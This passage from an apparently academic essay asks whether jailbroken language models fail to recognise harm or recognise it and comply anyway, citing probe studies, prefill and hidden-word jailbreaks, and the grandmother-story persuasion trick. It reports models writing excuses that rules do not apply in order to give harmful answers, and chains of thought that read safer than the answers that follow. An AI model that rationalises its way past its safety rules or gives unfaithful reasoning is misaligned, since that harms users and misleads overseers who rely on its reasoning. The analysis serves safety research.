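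The harm reading before the reasoning starts is even harder to interpret. Harmful requests scored as safe when Yong and Bach built the harmfulness direction from the model's response tokens, but as clearly unsafe when they built it from the prompt tokens. The drop after an excuse was similar with both directions, so the change in the reading is more trustworthy than its level. This makes it hard to use the level to show that the model recognised the harm from the start.

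The compliance reading at the end of the prompt was strongly positive in s1.1 and strongly negative in the original Qwen model, so s1.1 was ready to help before it had written any excuse.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The excuse a model gives in its chain of thought doesn't affect its answer if the model would have complied anyway. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts and five answers for each chain, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). If the chain of thought matters, answers that share a chain should have more similar scores than answers that share only the prompt. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

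| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction is built into the measure. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 answers is helpful and scores 1, and the other 24 are refusals and score 0. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. The helpful answer shares its chain of thought with four refusals, so that group has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the other four groups have a standard deviation of 0. The average over the five groups is 0.08, even if the chain of thought had no influence. The averages for the first three models may therefore exaggerate the effect.

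The drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way. All four models also had some prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. For one prompt on the DeepSeek Llama model, three chains of thought always led to refusal and two always led to full help. These cases are good evidence that the written reasoning can determine the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for each of two models and had the model rewrite its reasoning from successively later points. The outcome settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but in the DeepSeek Llama model it often depended on the first sentence. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model's average score was 0.00 when the reasoning opened by describing the request as something another person was asking, and 0.98 when it opened with the model itself trying to work out how someone might do it. Neither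 opening gave a reason for or against helping, so the difference here came from how the opening framed the task.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the later reasoning contributes much. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3 8B and two other open models. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The word at that position was a much weaker predictor. After the first fifth of the reasoning, answers sampled from the same point usually agreed. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

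The two studies are compatible. Many prompts get the same outcome almost every time, so a probe can predict it before the reasoning starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues' clearest effects come from the minority of prompts whose outcome varies. An early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since an openly harmful request may need little reasoning.

Agreement between answers at one point doesn't rule out a reversal later in the reasoning, so Ri and colleagues also tested individual passages. They had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and looked for swings between the two sides. They cut the reasoning before and after each swing, sampled 100 answers from each point, and calculated

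effect = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before),

where s is +1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. Suppose that a model refuses 70 times out of 100 before it writes that the user is probably a researcher, and 20 times out of 100 afterwards. The effect is −1 × (0.20 − 0.70) = 0.50, so the passage did what it appeared to do. If the model refuses only twice out of 100 at both points, it was going to comply anyway.

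Only 15% to 34% of chains of thought contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers were already on the same side. When a swing did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

### Changed assessment or rationalisation

If a model writes "this is harmful, but the user is probably a researcher" and then helps, *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that classifies harmful passages in reasoning, would call this *intent rationalization*, which means using a charitable view of the user to justify complying. The benchmark has a separate category for reasoning that reframes the task itself as harmless. Both labels are based on the text, but the same sentence could arise in three ways. The model may have changed its assessment because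 a researcher's request really is less worrying. It may have already been inclined to help and produced an excuse that made helping easier. Or the sentence may be unconnected to whatever determines the answer. The table shows what each possibility predicts.

| Test | Changed assessment | Excuse | Unconnected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence and let the model continue | Refuses more often | Finds another reason and complies | Still complies |
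| Block every sentence of this kind | Refuses more often | Refuses more often | Still complies |
| Have the user say that they are not a researcher | Refuses | Finds another reason and complies | Still complies |
| Read harm at the same neutral token before and after the sentence | Reading falls | Reading stays high | Reading doesn't change |

The third test is probably the most informative, because an assessment should change with the evidence, whereas a model can use any excuse available to it. The last test is the weakest because harm readings depend so much on wording. Yong and Bach came close to running the first test when they had the model rewrite its excuses, but they compared only the hidden states. Having the model continue from both versions to an answer would show whether refusals return and how often it produces a new excuse.

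Another of their experiments is some evidence that the excuses sometimes affect whether a model complies. When they attached s1.1's self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful requests, the prompts got past the safety training of the original Qwen model and of models from other families. But in a prompt, a sentence about a researcher looks like information from the user, so it may affect another model's response without having influenced the model that wrote it.

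The strongest evidence for rationalisation comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger's *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a few written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The rule-trained models were slower to learn to answer these requests, but by the end of training they gave harmful answers about as often as the original.

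In the rule-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% in the original model. In response to a request about using stolen credit card details, one model reasoned that the crime was non-lethal and so did not count as serious harm. The original model often treated such requests as ordinary optimisation problems.

Both kinds of model ended up complying at about the same rate, so the arguments were evidently not necessary for compliance. More plausibly, the reward made the models inclined to answer, and those with rules against it produced reasons why the rules didn't apply. The arguments therefore look much more like excuses than signs of a changed assessment, although researchers would still need to block them to find out whether the rule-trained models had come to depend on them. The experiment used a single model of moderate size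 and deliberately rewarded harmful answers, so it shows that training can produce rationalisation but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary reasoning models.

Conversely, reasoning can sound safer than the answer that follows. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives an example in which the chain of thought included a plan to avoid actual harmful content, but the answer contained messages encouraging self-harm. A separate safety classifier rated the reasoning safe and the answer harmful. The paper calls the reasoning unfaithful, but the chain of thought also treated the request as academic research, so the model may have classed the messages as a harmless simulation. Sampling answers with and without the research framing would help distinguish these explanations.

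## Whether "deceived" and "overpowered" remain separate categories

Some of the cases so far fit "deceived" or "overpowered" well, but many do not. In the table, "not established" marks points the experiments left open.

| Case | Where researchers read harm | Effect of the signal on behaviour | Could the model report it? | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' harmful requests, answered without a jailbreak | Last token of the request | Steering changes refusals, but the effect on these requests is not established | Yes for harmful requests in general, when asked | Overpowered on Llama 2, mixed on Llama 3 and Qwen2 |
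| Their models after training not to refuse | Last token of the request | Not established | Not established | Overpowered, if the signal still works |
| Persuasive rewordings | Last token of the request or prompt | Not established | Not established | Deceived in some cases, perhaps persuaded in others |
| Lindsey and colleagues' hidden word | Successive tokens of the answer | Activating the missing feature early could bring a refusal | Only after it had restated the request | Deceived, then briefly overpowered |
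| Kwon's prefill | Last token of the prompt, before the prefill | A large addition restored about half of refusals | Not established | Overpowered, though "bypassed" is closer |
| Zhang and colleagues' long answers | A marker inserted into the answer | Refusals returned after the marker | Yes, when asked | Unsettled |
| Yong and Bach's reasoning models | The chain of thought, around an excuse | Raising it made refusals more common | Yes, usually without being asked | Overpowered or persuaded |
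| Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models | The written reasoning only | Not established | They argued that the rules did not apply | Overpowered, if the arguments were excuses |

"Overpowered" appears in more rows than "deceived", partly because most of these studies used openly harmful requests, which are easy to recognise. "Overpowered" is also easier to establish.

### Two failures, two repairs

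The best reason to keep "deceived" and "overpowered" separate is that a fix for one failure does little for the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with the weapon request because it had not yet put the hidden word together. A stronger tendency to refuse whatever it recognised as harmful would not have helped at that point. Restating each request in plain words before answering might have helped, because the model refused soon after restating this one.

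A restatement would do much less for a prefilled model, whose harm score was already high before the attack began. Inserting an assistant marker helps by giving that recognition another chance to affect the output, as does training on answers that begin harmfully and turn into refusals. Yong and Bach's retraining is another case. Their model was already writing that requests were harmful, so 50 examples of safety reasoning are unlikely to have worked mainly by teaching it to notice harm.

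Choosing the wrong repair can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a developer mistakes a failure to recognize harm for a weak link between recognition and refusal, and makes the model refuse at lower harm readings. The model still answers well-disguised harmful requests because their readings stay low, but it refuses more harmless questions that contain alarming words, since their readings are often too high.

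Borderline cases would be a strong argument against the labels "deceived" and "overpowered" only if clear cases were rare or impossible to identify. A model that has not yet written out the hidden word is fairly clearly deceived. When the answer is prefilled, the model is fairly clearly overpowered, because it recognises and refuses the same request when nobody has started the answer.

### The claim that jailbroken models know better

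The division also matters for an argument about whether models share human values. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on LessWrong, argues against the view that capable models will easily acquire good values because those values are so common in their training data. "Don't help people cause obvious, serious harm" is about as simple as values get. Companies train models to follow it and have strong commercial reasons to succeed, yet attackers keep getting around it with simple tricks. The post concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule that work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. It calls this *inner misalignment*, meaning that a model has learned to pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it for.

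This argument depends on jailbroken models being overpowered. If they instead failed to recognise harmful requests, jailbreaks would show a lack of robustness. A footnote in the post rejects that interpretation because models "seem to know the rule and break it anyway".

The evidence supports this premise for prefills, for appended strings on Llama 2, and for many requests in languages with little training data, but not for the hidden word. For persuasive rewordings, the result depends on the model. The post is also not entirely consistent about the premise. It says models "still don't get it" when someone translates a request for a chemical weapon or puts it inside a data file, which sounds more like a failure of recognition.

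One commenter replied that alignment is a property of characters, and that a language model can simulate many of them. Some jailbreaks make the model play a character without scruples, so the usual assistant character is still aligned but isn't the one answering. On this view, a high harm signal shows what the model represents, but not whether the character it is playing cares. Andreoletti, who defended the post in the discussion, answered that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. Andreoletti argued that if good values came easily, it should also be easy to make the aligned character dominate, and considers jailbreaks strong evidence that it isn't. The commenter agreed with that.

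Another commenter objected that being fooled doesn't make someone immoral. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation. A defender of the argument replied that jailbreaks don't generally work by giving the model a false belief. Strings of gibberish, for example, contain no story that would justify an answer. The defender's preferred comparison was a person who lets someone talk them into murder while knowing it is wrong.

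The commenter who raised the point about characters thought this underestimated persuasion. Many jailbreaks invent circumstances that would make answering right. If a user's late grandmother really sang a dangerous recipe as a lullaby, the user already knows it, and repeating it does little further harm. The model is gullible to believe the story, but its moral judgement is reasonable given that story. The trick works only because the model has some grasp of such reasons.

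Nobody in the discussion knew how common these jailbreaks are, although one could find out by studying collections of real attacks. The same commenter noted that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. If such a jailbreak worked only because of its story, a paraphrase that kept the story should work about as well.

The post is most convincing about attacks that give the model no reason to help, though even there "inner misalignment" may be too strong a description. Kwon's evidence suggests that a prefill works largely through ordinary text continuation, which doesn't require the model to have a competing objective. The weaker conclusion, that safety training has not made the model follow the rule reliably, is hard to dispute.

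### Models that are persuaded or see nothing wrong

The grandmother story does not fit "deceived" or "overpowered" well. A persuaded model may represent the recipe as dangerous and still conclude that giving it to this user is acceptable. It has a false belief about the user but not about the recipe, and nothing overpowers its judgement, because its judgement favours answering. The model needs to be more sceptical about claims it cannot check. Better recognition of dangerous recipes would not fix the problem, and a stronger link from recognition to refusal would fix it only by making the model ignore good reasons for answering as well as bad ones.

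A model may also register harmful conduct as acceptable. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained small models to insult people who asked about weight loss and to reason that the hostility was protective. Probes for deception mostly missed these models. One of them apparently still recognised sensitive content internally, but this no longer led it to refuse. The task is artificial, and a model trained to write a justification need not believe it.

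Calling an output "harmful" can mean that it could hurt people or that one shouldn't produce it. A locksmith who teaches a class knows that some students could use the lessons for burglary, but sees nothing wrong with teaching them. A harm probe at best measures whether a model recognizes that an output could hurt people. A model that complies despite a high harm reading could therefore be overpowered, persuaded or unconflicted.

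Researchers could distinguish overpowered, persuaded and unconflicted models by showing each model its answer in a new conversation and asking whether giving it was right. An overpowered model should criticise the answer. A persuaded model should defend it if the user's story is included and criticise it otherwise. An unconflicted model should defend it either way. The test is imperfect because a model can repeat its developer's policy without having acted on it, but it would separate cases that a harm score cannot.

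### How the same case changes its label

The same model can be labeled differently depending on which token a researcher reads. Zhao and colleagues' models answered some harmful requests. A researcher who reads only the last token of those requests would call the models overpowered, while one who reads only the last token of the template might call them deceived. The second label is wrong if the template's last token mainly encodes refusal, which is still uncertain.

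The choice of threshold causes a similar problem. A harm score of +0.03 counts as recognising harm with a threshold of zero but not with a threshold of 0.05. The rule for combining token scores matters at least as much, as it did for Google DeepMind's linear probes.

The label can also change within a single answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was deceived when it started its answer and overpowered a few words later, so describing the model as "deceived" is incomplete without specifying when.

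Whether a model was deceived also depends on what it was supposed to recognise. In the example of the man following a former partner, the model was right about each answer, so calling it deceived makes sense only if the question is whether it recognised his plan.

"Overpowered" also suggests that the model resisted, and the prefill experiments gave little evidence of that. It is usually more accurate, though clumsier, to say that the model represented the harm but that representation did not determine the output.

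### A case in which both labels fit

All of these difficulties might disappear with perfect measurements. The next one would not. Take again a model that refuses whenever its harm signal, h, is greater than the pressure to comply, c:

refuse if h > c

For a plain request, h is 0.9 and c is 0.5, so the model refuses. Someone then puts the request in a context that lowers h to 0.6 and raises c to 0.7. Since 0.6 is less than 0.7, the model complies.

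The model refuses again if researchers restore h to 0.9 and leave c at 0.7, or if they restore c to 0.5 and leave h at 0.6. The jailbreak therefore needed both changes. The model was partly deceived, because it registered less harm, and also overpowered, because the pressure was greater than the harm it still registered.

Other contexts give clearer results. The table shows four contexts in which the model complies, and what it does after each repair.

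| h in the context | c in the context | h restored to 0.9 | c restored to 0.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Refuses | Complies | Deceived |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | Complies | Refuses | Overpowered |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Refuses | Refuses | Both, since each change was necessary |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Complies | Complies | Both, since each change was sufficient |

This extends Harding's test for misrepresentation, which restores only the harm signal. In the third row, that test alone would give "deceived", and a test that restored only the pressure would give "overpowered". Researchers have to run both tests to find the overlap.

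The relative contribution of the two changes depends on the scale used to measure them. In the original example, the difference between h and c fell from +0.4 to −0.1. The lower harm signal accounts for 0.3 of that 0.5 drop, or 60%, and the higher pressure for the other 40%. But the same rule can be written as refusing exactly when 1/c is greater than 1/h. On that scale, the harm signal accounts for 0.556 of a total change of 1.127, or 49%. The model's behaviour is identical under both descriptions, so the percentages mean little unless there is an independent reason to prefer one scale.

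Contexts that change both quantities are probably common. The excuses Yong and Bach studied both lowered the harm reading and raised the compliance reading. A persuasive story could do the same by making a request look more innocent and giving the model a reason to help.

The rule also treats compliance as a contest between h and c, which is the assumption that the prefill results put in doubt. A factor w for how much influence the harm signal has at that point makes the rule more realistic:

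refuse if w × h > c

Suppose w is normally 1 and a prefill reduces it to 0.5. Then w × h is 0.45, which is below the normal pressure of 0.5, so the model complies even though it registers as much harm as before and is under no extra pressure. "Overpowered" covers both this case and one in which c rises, but the repair here is to restore the signal's influence, because reducing the pressure would treat the wrong cause.

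### Information available for one task and not another

Philosophers have met similar problems with human belief. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to turn on the computer and check email instead. The friend surely knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use this knowledge when making the decision. Egan distinguishes such a *failure to bring to bear* from ignorance.

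Most formal models of belief can't represent this distinction because they assume that one body of belief guides everything a person does. In a *fragmented* model, different bodies of belief guide different tasks. Egan compares this to a person navigating with an atlas, using one map at a time.

The power cut is a good comparison for several of the cases in which "overpowered" is awkward. The friend wasn't using their knowledge of electricity, but not because they had an irresistible desire to read email. Similarly, a model hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer may be able to recognise the harm but be doing something that doesn't draw on that ability.

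*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes such states precisely with an *access table*, which lists the information that someone can use immediately in each kind of situation. In its example, Jack cannot name the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives there. We can't predict his answers just from whether he believes that she lives there, because the information he can use depends on the task.

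Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B fit the same arrangement. The percentages are for AdvBench requests with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place.

| What the model is doing | Information about harm it can use | Answers stopped or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its answer when asked | The answer is harmful | 99.2% |
| Beginning again after an inserted marker | The conversation calls for a refusal | 90.8% |
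| Continuing its answer | Little or none | 0.4% |

Gemma can say what is wrong with a harmful answer but doesn't stop itself from giving it. One row of the table suggests that Gemma knows the answer is harmful, and another suggests that it doesn't. Listing the two abilities separately shows that these results don't contradict each other. It also distinguishes Gemma from a model with the opposite pattern, which would stop a harmful answer but fail to say what was wrong with it. "Confused about harm" would fit both models equally well, so it wouldn't predict how either behaves.

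Elga and Rayo allow the information to be produced on demand. They compare it to ordering a book, where a buyer may care only that it arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. This is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't help determine whether Gemma had judged its answer harmful while writing it, because a judgement made on demand would produce the same table.

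The hidden-word case is harder for this approach. It resembles a puzzle that Elga and Rayo discuss, in which people try to think of an English word ending in "mt". People who can spell "dreamt" often have to search for it, even though they already have all the information they need. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku had every letter of the weapon's name.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragmentation reduces such failures to local ignorance. A weak chess player may consider both the rules and the positions of the pieces and still choose the worse move. The part of the player's mind that made the decision doesn't seem to have lacked any of these facts. Haiku's problem also looks like a failure to combine information, rather than a case of having it available only for other tasks.

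Access tables can include degrees of confidence. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, assign a separate set to each kind of choice. A model could then have a harm signal of 0.9 for one task and 0.6 for another. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the rival view that a person's confidence itself may change with the context. On Rowbottom's view, the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 would be a real loss of confidence, whereas on the fragmented view the stronger assessment may still be available for other purposes.

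One could test this by leaving the context in place and asking the model whether the request is harmful. A quick, confident "yes" would suggest that the assessment had persisted. A defender of Rowbottom's view could reply that the question changed the model's confidence again. Elga and Rayo answer a similar reply about Jack by arguing that something in his earlier state must explain why the answer came so easily. This seems right, though for a model the explanation could be just the text of the request, which it can read again.

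### Belief that is only partly there

In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, a typical believer's pattern of action and reaction. He does not divide beliefs by task, but he recognizes that some people match the pattern only partly. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they were not. He argues that they are in an *in-between* state, in which it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it.

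The model in Yong and Bach's paper called a white-supremacist website unethical, then explained how to make one. This is plausibly a borderline case of belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, researchers can list the ways in which the model behaved as if it believed what it wrote and the ways in which it did not, without deciding whether it really believed it.

They do have to specify which belief they mean. Many smokers are convinced that smoking is harmful. Complying with a request is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't believe the request is harmful, and better evidence that it doesn't believe it should refuse. A model can fully believe that a request is harmful while being somewhere between believing and not believing that it should refuse.

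In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends a more demanding standard, under which people who endorse a claim but don't live by it don't fully believe it. By that standard, a model that states a rule against causing harm but breaks it whenever someone supplies an excuse doesn't fully believe the rule. This undercuts the LessWrong post's premise that jailbroken models know the rule, but barely affects its conclusion that they haven't internalised it, because internalising a rule requires fully believing it.

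The idea of in-between belief explains why "deceived" and "overpowered" can both seem wrong, since each assumes a definite answer about whether the model recognised the harm. The idea is less useful for deciding how to fix the model, because an in-between model may answer requests it calls harmful or refuse requests it calls harmless, and these two failures need different fixes.

### Whether this makes knowledge too cheap

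In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Fragmented models predict that people will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But a fragment counts as active when it guides behaviour, so they predict only that people act on a belief when they act on it.

A weaker version requires only that believers act on a belief in at least some circumstances. Norby objects that this requirement is too easy to meet. Someone who knows that a man's tooth isn't gold may still go along with a remark about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving. They act as if the tooth were gold without believing it.

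Language models would meet this standard even more easily, because almost any chat model will call almost any harmful request harmful in some context, for instance when it plays a strict safety inspector. If that counted as knowing the request is harmful, no model would ever be deceived, and the "deceived" category would be empty by definition. Elga and Rayo reject this standard too. They would attribute a belief only if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief, a condition they take from Schwitzgebel. "Enough" is vague, but it excludes a model that recognises harm only while playing the inspector.

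Norby's charge of circularity is easier to answer for models than for people, because researchers can measure a harm signal without looking at the model's behaviour. One could claim that a model refuses whenever the signal is strong at the token where it chooses its next word. That claim is not circular, but the small DeepSeek reasoning model's behaviour at the inserted marker suggests it is probably false. Norby mentions a similar finding from psychology, that people do not always use knowledge that has become active. A useful theory would therefore have to explain what else is needed for a signal to affect behaviour.

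The number of situations in an access table is a more serious worry. If every prompt gets its own row, the table fits any behaviour without explaining it. Egan regards this as an urgent open problem for fragmented models. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing coverage of the behaviour against keeping the table systematic, which leaves a lot to judgement. With a language model, researchers have a better safeguard, since they can fix a few kinds of task in advance, fill in the table from one set of prompts, and check its predictions on another. In-between belief has the same problem, because it fits any mixed record until someone specifies which behaviour counts and how much.

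Some of the dispute is only about the word "belief". In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) tell readers who use the word more strictly to substitute "information". The table for Gemma 2 would be just as informative with that substitution.

### A more specific definition

These ideas suggest replacing the two labels with a statement, for each case, of how strong the harm information was at a given position and whether it was available for a given use. Harding's criteria provide a test of availability. Removing the information should change how the model performs the task, and restoring it should reverse the change.

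In the hidden-word case, harm information just before the answer was too weak to produce a refusal. In the prefill case, a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt could lead to a refusal before the answer began, but had much less effect once it had begun. These descriptions don't involve a contest, and they identify what a further experiment would have to change.

There are still two separate repairs. If harm information is weak for every use, the model needs better recognition. If it is available for reporting but not for refusing, the model needs a stronger link between the two. But a stronger link isn't always an improvement. Egan argues that people with unreliable ways of forming beliefs may be better off with fragmented beliefs, because fragmentation keeps mistakes from spreading to everything they do. Harm signals are also sometimes wrong, and a model that acted on all of them would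 refuse many harmless requests.

The statement about strength is the weakest part of the definition. A score of 0.975 from Kwon's probe and +0.03 from Zhao and colleagues' formula have no common unit, and neither is a degree of confidence. A score indicates strength only when compared with another, such as the score from the same probe, at the same position, for the plain form of the same request. This comparison fails if the context changes how the model encodes harm, so it needs a control with irrelevant text.

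Most existing experiments would provide only part of the information the statement needs, because they measure refusal, and sometimes reporting, but not other uses of harm information, such as writing a more frightening threat.

The definition doesn't fully describe persuaded and unconflicted models. Both may have strong harm information that is fully available for refusing, yet answer because they judge that they should. A fuller description would include what response the model judged to be right and which claims about the user that judgement depended on, and harm probes measure neither of these.
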